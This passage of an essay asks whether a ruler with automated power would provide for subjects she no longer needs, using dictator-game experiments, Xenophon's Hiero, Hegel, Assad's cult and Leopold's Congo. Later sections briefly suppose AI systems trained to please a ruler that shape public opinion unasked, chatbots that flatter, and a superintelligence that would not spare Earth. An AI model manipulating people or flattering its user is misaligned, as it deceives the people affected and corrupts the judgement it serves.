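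The audience in the model is rather gullible, because it gives full credit for anything it cannot check. If it gave only a tenth of that credit, with k at zero and the same twenty-to-one costs, the threshold would fall from 95 per cent to about 67 per cent. A ruler facing a sceptical audience would also have a reason to let inspectors in, since her good works would otherwise earn her little credit.

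The model's weakest assumption is that p and k are fixed. A ruler can lower p by closing the road to the hospital, and lower k by blaming an official or silencing those who saw the empty wards. If she is her own audience, p is the chance that she goes and looks. Brennan's survey of research on self-flattery is discouraging here. In one study, more than 90 per cent of American drivers rated themselves in the top half for driving ability. He argues that people who badly wanted to deserve a good opinion of themselves would take more trouble to check.

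Greater wealth alone does not change the threshold. If AI made real and imitation hospitals both a thousand times cheaper, d/c and the choice between them would not change. If AI cut the cost of faking footage faster than the cost of treating patients, the threshold would rise.

A ruler with more money than she can use may not have to choose, however, because she can pay for anything that is worth more to her than it costs. Provision meets that test if p times the value she places on a unit of esteem exceeds c. As c approaches zero, even a slight chance that somebody will see the real hospital is enough, and she may fund both the hospital and the flattering film about it. If there is no such chance, esteem gives her no reason to build the hospital at any positive price.

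### How little it might cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Scott Alexander estimates how little redistribution would keep people without savings as well off as they are now. If the economy grows 100-fold, 1 per cent of it would be enough, because that 1 per cent will be as large as the whole economy is today. After million-fold growth, which he associates with colonising the solar system, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. He notes that about 2 per cent of income in the United States already goes to others through charity and 25 per cent through government. He expects the rich to give enough, partly because many people making fortunes in AI have expressed interest in giving on this scale, though what the very rich give today is a separate question.

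The arithmetic is sound if the population does not grow much and if food, land and energy do not become more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. The comparison with present-day giving is less reassuring, because the governments that redistribute 25 per cent can be removed by voters, which makes that figure weak evidence of what a ruler would give voluntarily. The 2 per cent that goes through charity is a better guide, though not all of it reaches the poor.

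Alexander warns that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. He also considers rule by a few technology oligarchs a serious danger, but mainly to freedom, equality and the meaning of life rather than to living standards. Others think comfort is too low a standard. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) criticises a future scenario for presenting a permanent underclass, rich by 2026 standards, as a tolerable part of an otherwise wonderful outcome.

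The powerful may also refuse to help even when helping would take very little from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answering people who expect a superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that enclosed the Sun to capture its energy would give up less than a billionth of that energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, a request Arnault would refuse.

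The comparison is a little unfair to human rulers, since a man who turns down a stranger's request for $77 might still help a starving town. But Alexander's percentages depend on a ruler wanting, at least slightly, to provide. Multiplying her wealth by a million makes a weak wish sufficient, but it makes no difference if she has no wish to provide at all.

A ruler who has the wish may also have aims that conflict with it. Some people enjoy having others beneath them, and would enjoy it less if those others were comfortable. Perhaps more commonly, a ruler wants to stay in control. People are harder to control when they have schooling, free time and the means to talk to one another, and economic growth does not reduce that difficulty. A faint wish to be generous can outweigh an expense of one part in a million, but it may not outweigh an equally faint wish to keep people down, which would also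 cost almost nothing to satisfy.

The two wishes conflict less over some goods than others. Food and medicine pose little threat to a ruler who has automated police, so she might supply them freely while cutting off travel and communication. Outsiders would then have little chance of finding out if she stopped feeding her subjects.

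## Experiments in which one side holds all the power

Economists have tested how people treat someone who can neither help nor harm them. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money, often $10, to share with a stranger however he likes. The stranger has to accept the result, even if it is nothing. Neither learns who the other is and they play only once, so the stranger cannot reward or punish him later. Economists call the person with the money the dictator, but "divider" is less confusing in a discussion of rulers.

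Most dividers give some of the money away, although a divider who wanted only money would keep it all. In 2011, Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred dictator games. On average, dividers gave away about 28 per cent of the money, and 36 per cent of them gave nothing.

These gifts give a dependent population some reason for hope, since the stranger has nothing to bargain with either, but how much depends on the divider's motive. He may want the stranger to have the money, or he may want to avoid looking mean to the stranger, the experimenter or himself. A ruler who only wanted to avoid looking mean could stop giving once she had an excuse or a way to hide.

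Giving also depends on the divider's other options. John List in 2007 and Nicholas Bardsley in 2008 let dividers take money from the stranger as well as give it. Engel's analysis found no reliable effect from this option, but Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated his analysis and found that it reduces giving substantially. His other results held up. The likely reason for the reduction is that giving nothing looks mean when it is the worst thing a divider can do, but fairly decent when he could have taken the stranger's money. A ruler can nearly always take more than he does, and so can see himself as restrained.

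### Giving unseen

In most dictator games the stranger does not know who the divider is, but the experimenter does. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a working paper for a study they published in 1994, designed a version in which nobody could know. One participant acted as monitor and handed out 14 envelopes. Twelve held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only slips. Each divider opened his envelope inside a cardboard box, kept ten items in any mixture of bills and paper, and returned the rest, so all the envelopes came back equally thick. Strangers in another room then each picked one. Because two envelopes had never held money, a stranger who found only paper could not be sure that a divider had kept all the bills.

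Of the 36 people who had money to divide, two thirds left nothing, and 84 per cent left nothing or $1. Two left half, and one left $9. The average gift therefore works out to about $1 out of $10, and roughly a quarter of the total came from the person who left $9.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people are generous mainly because of what they think others expect, and much less because they privately prefer fairness. Their procedure may have exaggerated the effect, since handing out some envelopes with no money in them could make giving nothing seem normal. Still, a third of the dividers gave something even though nobody could find out.

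Dividers also gave significantly less when they thought they had earned the role by scoring well in a current affairs quiz. Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had found a larger difference in earlier experiments, in which two people bargained face to face over $14 and one of them could take $12 without the other's consent. When chance decided who had the advantage, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, which cost the stronger person $5. When people had won the advantage in a game, and the instructions confirmed that they had earned it, only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly, and the stronger person took $12.52 on average. This fits Weber's view that fortunate people want to believe they deserve their fortune, and it suggests that this belief, which would come easily to a ruler who had built a company or won a war, makes them less willing to share.

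Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether people would pay to keep a stranger from knowing about the game. Forty dividers first decided how to share $10 with a stranger, and offered $2.40 on average. Before the strangers had heard anything, the experimenters offered each divider $9 to leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been any money to share. A divider who cared only about money should have refused, because he could stay and keep all $10. So should one who cared about the stranger, because he could keep $9 and give the stranger the other dollar. Eleven of the 40 left, as did 9 of 21 in a second study. Across both studies, 17 of the 43 people who had meant to give something left.

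Other dividers played a private version, in which the stranger received any gift as an unexplained bonus for a different task. Only 1 of 24 paid to leave, presumably because staying no longer risked disappointing the stranger. Thirteen of the 24 still gave something. The group's average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance.

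Later experiments suggest that hiding the decision from the stranger has little effect on its own on how much people give. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, extended the private version and found that telling recipients about the decision did not substantially change it. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, used a procedure that also hid each choice from the experimenter. They found that people gave no differently to recipients who knew about the game than to recipients who did not know they were in an experiment. The people who still give under such conditions probably want the recipient to have the money.

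Many people seem to want to avoid being asked to give. In *Reluctant altruism*, Vu and Molho describe shoppers who avoided an entrance where they could see charity collectors. In another study, people recycled fewer bottles when the machine let them donate their deposit to charity. A ruler has many more ways to avoid requests. She can refuse petitions, travel by air and live far from the people who might ask her for something.

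Dana and colleagues compare their results to Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who used a ring of invisibility to murder the king and take the kingdom. They point out that the ring did not make Gyges invincible, and they suspect that invisibility gives a person more freedom to do wrong than invincibility does. A ruler with automated police would be close to invincible, but her subjects would still know who was starving them. If the experiments are a guide, knowing that her subjects despised her might restrain her somewhat, until she found a way to hide what she was doing.

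### Excuses

People can hide a selfish choice by making it look like bad luck. In an experiment that the economists James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim published in 2009, each divider had $20 to split with a stranger. The stranger knew that a computer might overrule the divider and hand over a fixed amount, which was nothing in some rounds and $1 in others, but saw only how much arrived. As the chance of the computer stepping in rose, fewer dividers split the money evenly and more gave exactly the amount the computer would have given, even when that was $1 rather than nothing. The dividers knew what they had done, so the excuse was meant for the stranger. A ruler can use bad weather or a failed harvest in the same way, by letting people go as hungry as the weather alone might have left them.

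Other excuses convince the person who makes them. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber let dividers choose either $5 each or $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. When dividers could see all the payoffs, 74 per cent chose the even split. In another version the stranger's payoffs were hidden, and the $6 option was equally likely to be better or worse for the stranger. Dividers could find out which by clicking a button, but only 56 per cent did, according to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. Where the $6 option was in fact worse for the stranger, 37 per cent of dividers chose the even split.

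Generosity also fell when two people decided together and the stranger did badly only if both chose selfishly. That may matter for rule by a small group, because each member can tell himself that the others could have objected.

People might have left the button alone because clicking was a nuisance, or because doing nothing feels less blameworthy than doing harm. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) addressed both possibilities by replacing the button with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. About half the dividers still chose not to look. The experiment had only 27 dividers, so the percentages are rough, but the share of even splits fell from 78 to 22 per cent. Larson and Capra asked the recipients to guess why anyone would choose not to look, and one wrote that it is "better to remain in denial".

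Larger studies have confirmed that people use ignorance in this way, though the effect is smaller than it first appeared. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis led by Linh Vu, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and the option of avoiding it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025) ran the experiment with 7,978 people in countries including Nigeria, Japan and Brazil. Generous choices fell from 60 to 41 per cent, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*.

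Excuse-making may explain only some of this behaviour. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had 878 people share money with charities online. About 23 per cent did not look at the information offered when their own money was at stake, and 20 per cent did not look when they were choosing between two charities and had nothing to gain. Even when looking would only have shown which option gave a charity more, 13 per cent did not look. Only about a fifth of the people who avoided information about their own choice behaved like people looking for an excuse. About a third ignored the information in every situation, which suggests inattention, and a smaller group seemed to dislike difficult choices.

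| Study | Generous choices when people knew the effects | Generous choices when they could avoid knowing | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 74% | 37% | 37 |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 56 |
| *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* | 60% | 41% | 19 |
| tho Pesch and colleagues | 77% | 65% | 12 |

In the two larger studies, between a sixth and a third of generous choices disappear when people can choose not to know, but most remain. In the 2026 experiment, 61 per cent of people were generous whether or not they could avoid knowing, 19 per cent were selfish both times, and 17 per cent were generous only when they had to know. The 61 per cent is probably somewhat high, because less generous participants were more likely to drop out. Still, *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller, 2014) seems to go too far in arguing that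 people mainly pursue their own interest as long as they can appear fair, even to themselves.

A ruler may avoid a report on hunger to protect her conscience, or she may never get round to reading it. The reason matters little to the people going hungry, but it affects what might help them. Vu and Molho describe an experiment by Zachary Grossman in which people received the information unless they asked not to, and far fewer stayed ignorant. An inattentive ruler might therefore do more for her subjects if news of their condition reached her automatically. But she decides what reaches her, and officials who see that bad news annoys her may stop sending it.

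### Being watched

If people give in order to look good, they should give more in public. Vu and Molho cite a meta-analysis of 117 studies, with 788,164 participants, in which being observed made people only slightly more generous. In the 20-country experiment, the same people made choices in private and in a public setting, where they knew the researchers would publish their decisions online for every participant to see. They were hardly any more generous in public.

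This is weak evidence against reputation as a motive, since the choices appeared under pseudonyms. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) notes that people might care much more about an audience that could follow their reputation and act on it. In another study, donors gave more to charity when a peer would see the donation. People in a 42-country experiment also cooperated more when other participants could see what they did. A ruler may still care what a few people she knows think of her, even if she is indifferent to the opinion of millions she never meets.

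Guilt seems to have had more influence than shame in the 20-country study. People who said they would feel more guilt about an offence than shame at being caught were generally more generous, but their generosity also depended more on whether they knew the facts. Conscience can therefore partly replace an audience, but a ruler prone to guilt has an especially strong reason to avoid learning about suffering, for instance by not visiting the hospital.

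### From ten dollars to a country

The sums in these games are tiny. In the hidden-payoff game, a divider who chose the even split gave up one dollar and the stranger gained four. Few people would think hard about a dollar, and some may give it up because it is a cheap way to feel decent. They might behave differently with a fortune. But a very rich ruler could give away a tenth of her wealth without noticing any change in her life, which is not true of a student with $10. No player in these games has to give up control, which a ruler may value more than money.

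Dividers also know nothing about the stranger, so they have no reason to think he deserves to be poor, whereas rulers usually have opinions about their subjects and may be fond of them, remember a rebellion, or think them lazy. The experiments with earned positions suggest that a ruler who believes she deserves what she has will give less than a divider chosen by chance, and holding power may itself change how people behave.

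Most of the games last a single round, whereas a ruler makes the same kind of decision for decades. Ignorance might be harder to keep up over that time, as evidence accumulates. Participants in the 2026 experiment made decisions over ten days and were less likely to avoid information in the later rounds, but ten days is much shorter than a reign. A ruler could also get used to avoiding information and build a court that makes it easy to do so.

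Another problem is that a dependent population may have only one ruler, so the average gift is a poor guide to what it would receive. Hoffman's hidden dividers gave away a tenth of their money on average, well above the 1 per cent that Alexander thought enough after hundredfold growth, but two thirds of them gave nothing, and one person who left $9 raised the average. If many rich and independent people were in charge, the generous ones could make up for the rest in the same way, but people with a single ruler would depend on her being among the third who give.

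## Whether the admiration of subjects is worth having when it can be compelled

Unlike a player in a dictator game, a ruler with automated police can make a whole country thank her without giving it anything. If forced thanks satisfied her, her wish for admiration would do her subjects no good. Several philosophers have argued that they would not, because people who force others to admire them do not get what they wanted.

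### The tyrant's complaint

In the fourth century BC the Greek writer Xenophon wrote *Hiero*, an imagined conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, who had ruled the Sicilian city of Syracuse as a tyrant about a century earlier. Simonides supposes that tyrants put up with the dangers of their position for the sake of honour, since everyone obeys them, stands up when they come in and makes way for them in the street. He thinks that love of honour most distinguishes men from animals, and that no human pleasure comes closer to the divine than being honoured.

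Hiero replies that his subjects' shows of respect are not honour. He compares them to the favours he extorts from lovers, which give him no pleasure. People rise from their seats for an oppressor out of fear, he says, and they bring presents to a man they hate just when they expect him to hurt them. People honour someone when they think he can do them good, praise him unprompted and rise from their seats "through love and not through fear".

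Fear also spoils the gratitude a tyrant might expect for his gifts. Hiero says that the friend he has helped most is keenest to get away from him, since nobody believes a tyrant's gift is his own until he has carried it out of the tyrant's reach. A dependent population might feel the same about a hospital that the ruler could close whenever she liked. To earn the gratitude people feel for a secure gift, she would have to make the gift hard to take back.

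Hiero has also lost the people whose good opinion he most wants. He can recognise brave, wise and just men as well as anyone, but he fears that the brave will fight for freedom, the wise will plot, and the public will want the just to rule instead of him. Once he has got rid of them, he is left with dishonest, self-indulgent and servile men, whose admiration is worth little.

Simonides asks why no tyrant ever gives up power if tyranny is so miserable. Hiero answers that he could never repay everyone he has robbed or serve all the prison terms he has imposed. A ruler who has done enough harm may similarly decide that building hospitals will never win her subjects over, and then her wish for their esteem gives her no reason to build them.

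### What Simonides recommends

Simonides is more hopeful. He thinks a ruler can win affection more easily than a private person can, because people enjoy a greeting or a sickbed visit more when it comes from someone important, and they thank a ruler more for a gift half the size. Hiero objects that he has to collect money, punish people and keep mercenaries, all of which make his subjects hate him. Simonides advises him to leave the punishments to others and hand out the prizes himself. He suggests prizes for good farming, honest dealing and discovering new sources of revenue.

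Simonides advises Hiero to have his mercenaries protect everybody, including farmers in the country. Hiero should spend his own money on the city's walls, temples, harbours and markets instead of on his palace. He should also stop racing chariots against private citizens and compete instead with the rulers of other cities over whose city flourishes most. Simonides promises that if Hiero wins, his people will love him and he will have nothing to fear.

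Most of what Simonides recommends provides for Hiero's subjects, although having other people do the punishing only improves how Hiero looks. Xenophon ends the dialogue with Simonides still talking, so readers don't learn whether Hiero was persuaded. It is also unclear how Hiero would know that the plan had worked. Simonides tells him to keep his mercenaries even when his subjects love him, since some people behave well only when they are afraid of armed men. Citizens who cheered for Hiero would therefore still be doing so in front of his soldiers.

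Machines would remove many of Hiero's other troubles. He has servants taste his food, and he fears his own guards, who could earn more by murdering him than by protecting him. He cannot enjoy a good harvest, because he thinks citizens are humbler when they are poor. A ruler with reliable automated guards could worry less about these things and might have less reason to keep people poor. But the guards could not make anyone's respect sincere, so she would still share Hiero's complaint about honour.

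The real Hiero seems to have been less particular about praise than Xenophon's character. Takakjy (2017), in *Xenophon the Literary Critic*, notes that the historical Simonides wrote victory odes for him and was notorious for greed, and she reads the dialogue partly as an attack on such poetry. Pindar, who also wrote for Hiero, told him in one ode to keep spending if he always wanted to hear sweet things about himself. In Xenophon's version, Hiero finds that his wealth has not bought his subjects' admiration and that showing it off isolates him.

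The odes are some evidence that a ruler will pay for praise even when everyone knows he bought it. But the poets also offered him fame in the rest of the Greek world, among people he could not frighten, so the odes do not show that bought praise from his own subjects would have satisfied him.

### Masters and equals

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave a more general reason why forced respect should disappoint the person who receives it. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), he argued that people can be sure they are free and independent only if somebody else acknowledges them as such. He imagined two people who fight for this acknowledgement, risking their lives to prove that they care about something more than staying alive. If one kills the other, the winner has nobody left to acknowledge him. If one gives in out of fear of death, he becomes the other's servant.

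In Hegel's account, the master wanted to be acknowledged by an independent person, but by winning he has made the servant dependent on him. The servant does acknowledge him, but Hegel calls the result "one-sided and unequal", and the harder the master presses his victory, the less the servant's opinion can mean to him.

Hegel goes on to argue that the servant gains something the master lacks, because he shapes things through his work and comes to recognise his own mind in them. A dependent population could not count on this, since its ruler would have no work for it. But the master's problem would remain even if machines did all the work, because he would still have only frightened people to acknowledge him.

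Scholars disagree about whether Hegel was describing real masters and servants. According to Cambridge University Press's blog, some recent interpreters think he was describing a relation within a single mind, between pure reason and the lower faculties. His reasoning about recognition may be sound on either reading, but it is not evidence of how powerful people feel.

Alexandre Kojève, who taught Hegel to many leading French intellectuals in a Paris seminar in the 1930s (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)*), turned Hegel's story of master and slave into a theory of history. According to Moreno Guinea's *Tyranny and Political Philosophy* (2021), Kojève argued that masters fight for recognition but reach a dead end, because they are recognised only by slaves, whom they consider inferior. In his account, slaves move history forward by working and eventually free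 themselves. Kojève expected history to end in a worldwide classless state where every citizen is recognised, and he thought a tyrant might have to create it.

Kojève's argument implies that a ruler who wants satisfying admiration should improve her subjects' lives until she can respect their opinion. They would need schooling, security and the freedom to disagree with her, which is much more than food and medicine. She would also have to give up much of her power over them, and many rulers might prefer to keep it and go without the satisfaction.

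The political philosopher Leo Strauss, whose 1948 study of the *Hiero* began a long debate with Kojève, thought Kojève valued honour too highly. Strauss defended the classical view that wisdom ranks above honour, and that honour is worth having only from people who know what deserves it. Moreno Guinea illustrates this with Athens, where the people honoured the general Alcibiades for his power and sentenced Socrates to death. On this view, most people honour whoever gives them money or a share in power.

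Strauss also doubted that Kojève's state would satisfy its citizens. A humble citizen might have equal rights and opportunities, but only the head of state would be "really satisfied". Strauss expected unwise people to end up running the state, and Moreno Guinea adds that they would probably have to suppress philosophers to stay in power. In that case, even the head of state would hear from people afraid to disagree.

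If Strauss is right about what most people honour, a ruler could win her subjects' sincere admiration by giving them things, which would suit them. But if she shared Strauss's low opinion of their judgement, she would not much want their admiration. She might care only what a few wise people thought, or not want admiration at all. Kojève allowed for this last possibility when he wrote that a man may work hard and risk his life simply for the joy of carrying out his project. A ruler of that sort might redesign a whole society without asking its inhabitants whether they liked it.

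### What force cannot take

Xenophon's and Hegel's arguments suggest that subjects have some hold over a ruler who needs nothing else from them. It depends on four premises:

1. The ruler wants her subjects' sincere esteem, and would not be content with praise or submission.
2. She cannot produce esteem by force.
3. She can tell, at least roughly, whether their esteem is sincere.
4. Her subjects think better of her if she treats them well.

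If all four are true, subjects have something the ruler wants and cannot seize, which gives her a reason to treat them well. This holds only while they are free to judge her for themselves.

The second premise follows from Brennan and Pettit's point that people cannot form judgements at will. For the same reason, subjects cannot withhold esteem as striking workers withhold labour. They cannot agree to stop admiring the ruler on Monday and start again once she reopens the clinics. They can only hold the opinion they have of her and, if they dare, express it.

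The third premise is doubtful whenever it is dangerous for subjects to say they don't admire the ruler. Suppose that 30 per cent of subjects really admire her. If people can speak freely, and nine in ten of her admirers praise her but only one in ten of the others do, then about 79 per cent of the people she hears praising her mean it. If everyone has to praise her, only 30 per cent mean it, and she learns nothing from their praise. She could then build hospitals everywhere and double the number of true admirers without hearing any more praise, so she would see no reward for treating people better.

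The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Since each person sees only what others say and do in public, many people can dislike the government while thinking that few others do. Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. A ruler whose subjects are under this kind of pressure has no good grounds for believing that they admire her, though she may believe it anyway.

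A ruler could use an AI system that read everyone's private messages to estimate whether her subjects admired her without letting them speak openly, but people who knew about the system would be careful what they wrote to their friends. A secret ballot would tell her more if her subjects believed it was secret, but they would have little reason to believe that in a country full of automated surveillance. To get an honest answer, she would have to give up some of her ability to punish people for it.

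### A cult that nobody had to believe

All this assumes that the ruler wants sincere admiration. Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000, presided over a cult whose official publicity called him the father, the gallant knight and even the country's premier pharmacist. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen, in *Ambiguities of Domination*, found that most Syrians did not believe these claims, and neither did the people who wrote them.

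Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, explains why Assad's government spent scarce resources on obviously false rituals. It wanted people to act "as if" they revered him. Crowds held up placards that together formed his face, people signed oaths in blood, and shopkeepers displayed his picture in their windows. These performances taught people what they could safely say and made them accomplices. Each person also saw everyone else obeying, and so felt alone in his disbelief. The more absurd the performance, the more clearly it showed that the regime could make people obey.

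The cult became a tool of discipline in the 1980s, after the regime had defeated the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama and Assad's brother Rifaat had tried to seize power. Imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s, and Wedeen thinks the cult partly took their place. Syrians made fun of it in jokes, cartoons and television comedies, which let them discover how many others disbelieved it too. But people who laughed at the placards were still obeying when they held them up. After Assad died, one of Rifaat's sons went on television to distance himself from Rifaat and declare that the family had no father but Hafez.

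Assad's regime clearly benefited greatly from praise that nobody meant. This is weaker evidence about what satisfies a ruler, because Wedeen studied how the cult produced obedience, not how Assad felt about it. A ruler with automated police would not need a cult to make people obey, so if she kept one, it would presumably be because she enjoyed it.

A ruler might enjoy compelled praise because it is insincere. Some people like making others submit, and a man who praises you against his will demonstrates your power over him better than one who means it. Hegel thought that compelled recognition would leave the master unsatisfied, but he may have overestimated how much masters want recognition that is freely given. Sincere esteem gives subjects no leverage over a ruler who prefers submission, since she can force as much submission as she likes.

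Wedeen distinguishes the Syrian regime's cult, which relied on pretence, from its distribution of goods and services, which won it some genuine loyalty. She mentions students, teachers and salaried professionals among the people whom welfare policies had protected. So a government that could compel crowds to cheer still found real loyalty worth paying for. But it also needed teachers and professionals to do their jobs, so its spending on them is poor evidence of what a ruler would do for people she did not need.

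### Making people admire the ruler

AI could undermine the second premise. Threats affect what people say but leave them free to think what they like. A ruler who could use AI to change what people thought could produce sincere esteem.

An optimist might answer that a ruler would have little reason to coerce her subjects. Even if nobody can overthrow her, she may care what people think of her, and a capable AI adviser would know that beating people does not make them fond of you. The most direct way to win their good opinion would be to give them what they want. But the optimist must concede that the ruler could tell the AI to find some way of making everyone think highly of her. His only reply is that this seems at odds with what people usually want when they seek approval.

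The mildest way to compel admiration would be to control what people hear. If subjects believe that the ruler ended a famine she in fact caused, they may sincerely admire her for it. Like Brennan's seminar speaker, she might enjoy their admiration despite knowing the truth.

A ruler could go further and shape people's judgement itself, perhaps with AI tutors and companions that talked to them every day from childhood and learned what moved each of them. Hegel's objection is stronger here than in the case he described, because his servant at least formed his own opinion of the master, even if he had to hide it. This ruler would have formed her subjects' opinion for them, so their praise would really come from her, like the Christmas cards that Milne's King John sent himself.

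She might avoid that thought by not learning how the AI had done it, much as many dividers chose not to look at the stranger's payoffs. She could tell her AI to keep the public happy with her, then never ask about its methods. After some years she might honestly believe she had earned the public's admiration. If developers had trained the AI to please her, it might do this without being told to.

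A ruler could also secure sincere esteem without tampering with anyone's judgement, by choosing her audience. She could keep close by the subjects who already admired her and send the rest where she would never meet them. The people she sent away would lose whatever influence they had over her.

A ruler might even do without human admirers. Chatbots already flatter their users, and she could surround herself with artificial companions that constantly praised her. Hiero's complaint would apply to them too, because a system built to praise her would do so however she behaved. But people can enjoy flattery even when they recognize it, and a ruler who heard nothing else might forget how it differs from sincere praise, so her subjects would be unwise to count on her tiring of it.

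An AI system's approval might be worth more to a ruler if it could also disapprove. Suppose it assessed her government honestly and sometimes told her that she was failing. It would be a better judge than a frightened subject, and probably better informed than a free one. If she valued its opinion, and it judged her by how her subjects lived, she would have a reason to look after them. She could have it retrained when it criticized her, but she would then know, at least for a while, that its praise was worthless.

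Some rulers might refuse all these substitutes and insist on honest admiration from free people, but even they would not need it from everyone. A few hundred people with secure incomes and permission to criticise could give a ruler as much sincere esteem as she had time to enjoy. The millions outside that circle would have to hope that its members would think less of her if she treated outsiders badly.

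## The opinion of peers and foreign publics

A ruler who ignores what her subjects think may still want other rulers, foreign journalists or rich friends abroad to think well of her. Unlike Hiero's subjects, these outsiders can say what they really think of her.

Help from outsiders depends on several steps, any of which can fail. Somebody has to get news of the subjects' condition out of the country. People abroad have to believe it and think worse of the ruler as a result. The ruler has to learn of their disapproval and care about it. Even then, she may deny the reports or punish whoever sent them instead of treating her subjects better. The subjects contribute only information, which they can supply even if nobody needs their labour.

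### Leopold II and the Congo

Leopold II, who became king of the Belgians in 1865, wanted a colony, and he got one largely by passing for a philanthropist. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded an association that promised to bring science and civilisation to central Africa and fight the slave trade. The United States recognised the association's flag in 1884, and the European powers soon did the same. From 1 July 1885 Leopold was absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory more than 75 times the size of Belgium. It belonged to him personally, and the Belgian parliament had no say in how he ran it.

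In the 1890s demand for bicycle tyres made wild rubber valuable. Leopold's officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to gather it. They held women hostage until the men brought in enough, burned villages that resisted and killed people who fell short. Soldiers had to prove that they had not wasted their cartridges, so they brought back severed hands, some from living people. Estimates of how far the population fell under Leopold's rule range from 1.2 million to 10 million. They vary so much partly because nobody had counted the population beforehand, and they include the effects of epidemics, famine and falling birth rates.

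Leopold's good reputation protected him for much of this time. In 1889 he hosted an international conference against slavery, at which the other powers let him charge import duties, supposedly to pay for fighting slavers. The next year George Washington Williams, a Black American historian who had once admired Leopold, travelled up the Congo River and published an open letter accusing his government of cruelty and fraud. Leopold's supporters attacked Williams's character, and no government acted. Williams died in 1891. When missionaries' reports began to embarrass Leopold, he appointed a commission in 1896 to protect the Congolese. He filled it with missionaries who lived far from the main rubber districts, and the criticism died down for a while.

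Edmund Morel, a clerk at the Liverpool company that carried the Congo's trade, uncovered the system by reading shipping records. He noticed that the company's ships reached Antwerp full of rubber and ivory but sailed back carrying mainly soldiers, guns and ammunition. Nobody was sending goods to pay for the rubber, so he concluded that people were gathering it at gunpoint. He left his job in 1901 to campaign. The House of Commons took up the matter in 1903, and Roger Casement, the British consul, spent that summer interviewing people in the interior. Britain published his report in early 1904. Morel, Casement and the missionary Henry Grattan Guinness then founded the Congo Reform Association, whose speakers showed audiences in Britain and the United States photographs of mutilated children.

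Leopold paid journalists and lobbyists to defend him, and they pointed to cruelty in Britain's own colonies. In 1904 he sent out a commission of inquiry, probably hoping it would clear him, but it confirmed much of what Casement had found. Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908 and, as part of the settlement, granted Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. He had the Free State's archives burned and died the following year.

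Leopold cared about his reputation, but for two decades he protected it with conferences, commissions and newspaper articles, without giving up the rubber. Others were able to take the Congo from him because he was weak in ways that a ruler with automated forces would not be. He was a constitutional king who had to deal with a parliament, and Belgium was a small neutral country that relied on Britain and other powers to guarantee its safety. Morel also had the support of merchants, who resented Leopold for shutting them out of a territory he had promised to open to free trade.

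Annexation helped to end the worst of the rubber terror, though the Belgian colony kept using forced labour, and plantations in Asia were about to undercut wild rubber anyway. The campaign probably saved many lives, but it started about ten years after the forced collection of rubber did. Morel could detect the crime from Liverpool only because Leopold was exporting what his subjects produced. A ruler who stopped feeding people she had no use for would leave much less evidence in shipping records.

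### Honour in China and Britain

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks that concern for honour can do much more than this. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he asks why some cruel customs ended suddenly, long after people had heard the arguments against them. He argues that people gave up these customs when they began to feel dishonoured by them. He defines honour as a right to respect, which people can lose in the eyes of others who share their code.

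Foot-binding in China is his best example of outsiders' influence. Chinese critics had attacked the custom for centuries. After foreign powers repeatedly defeated China in the nineteenth century, educated Chinese worried more about how their country looked abroad. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that foreigners ridiculed China for foot-binding. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural county south of Beijing, about 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, and no girl born after 1919 had them.

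Foreign mockery may have hurt so much because foreign armies had just won. Kang also argued that foot-binding weakened the nation, which mattered to a country that expected to be at war again. A ruler whom nobody could defeat might feel the mockery less, or think less of the foreigners. The families who gave up foot-binding were also deciding about their own daughters, so their example is weak evidence of how people treat strangers.

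Atlantic slavery is a better test, because the Africans who stood to gain from abolition could offer British people almost nothing in return. Appiah argues that campaigners came to see slavery as a stain on Britain's honour, and that British manual workers felt insulted by a system that treated their kind of labour as fit for slaves. Disapproval alone had achieved little. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown stresses that people can hold a principle without feeling compelled to act on it. Many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing.

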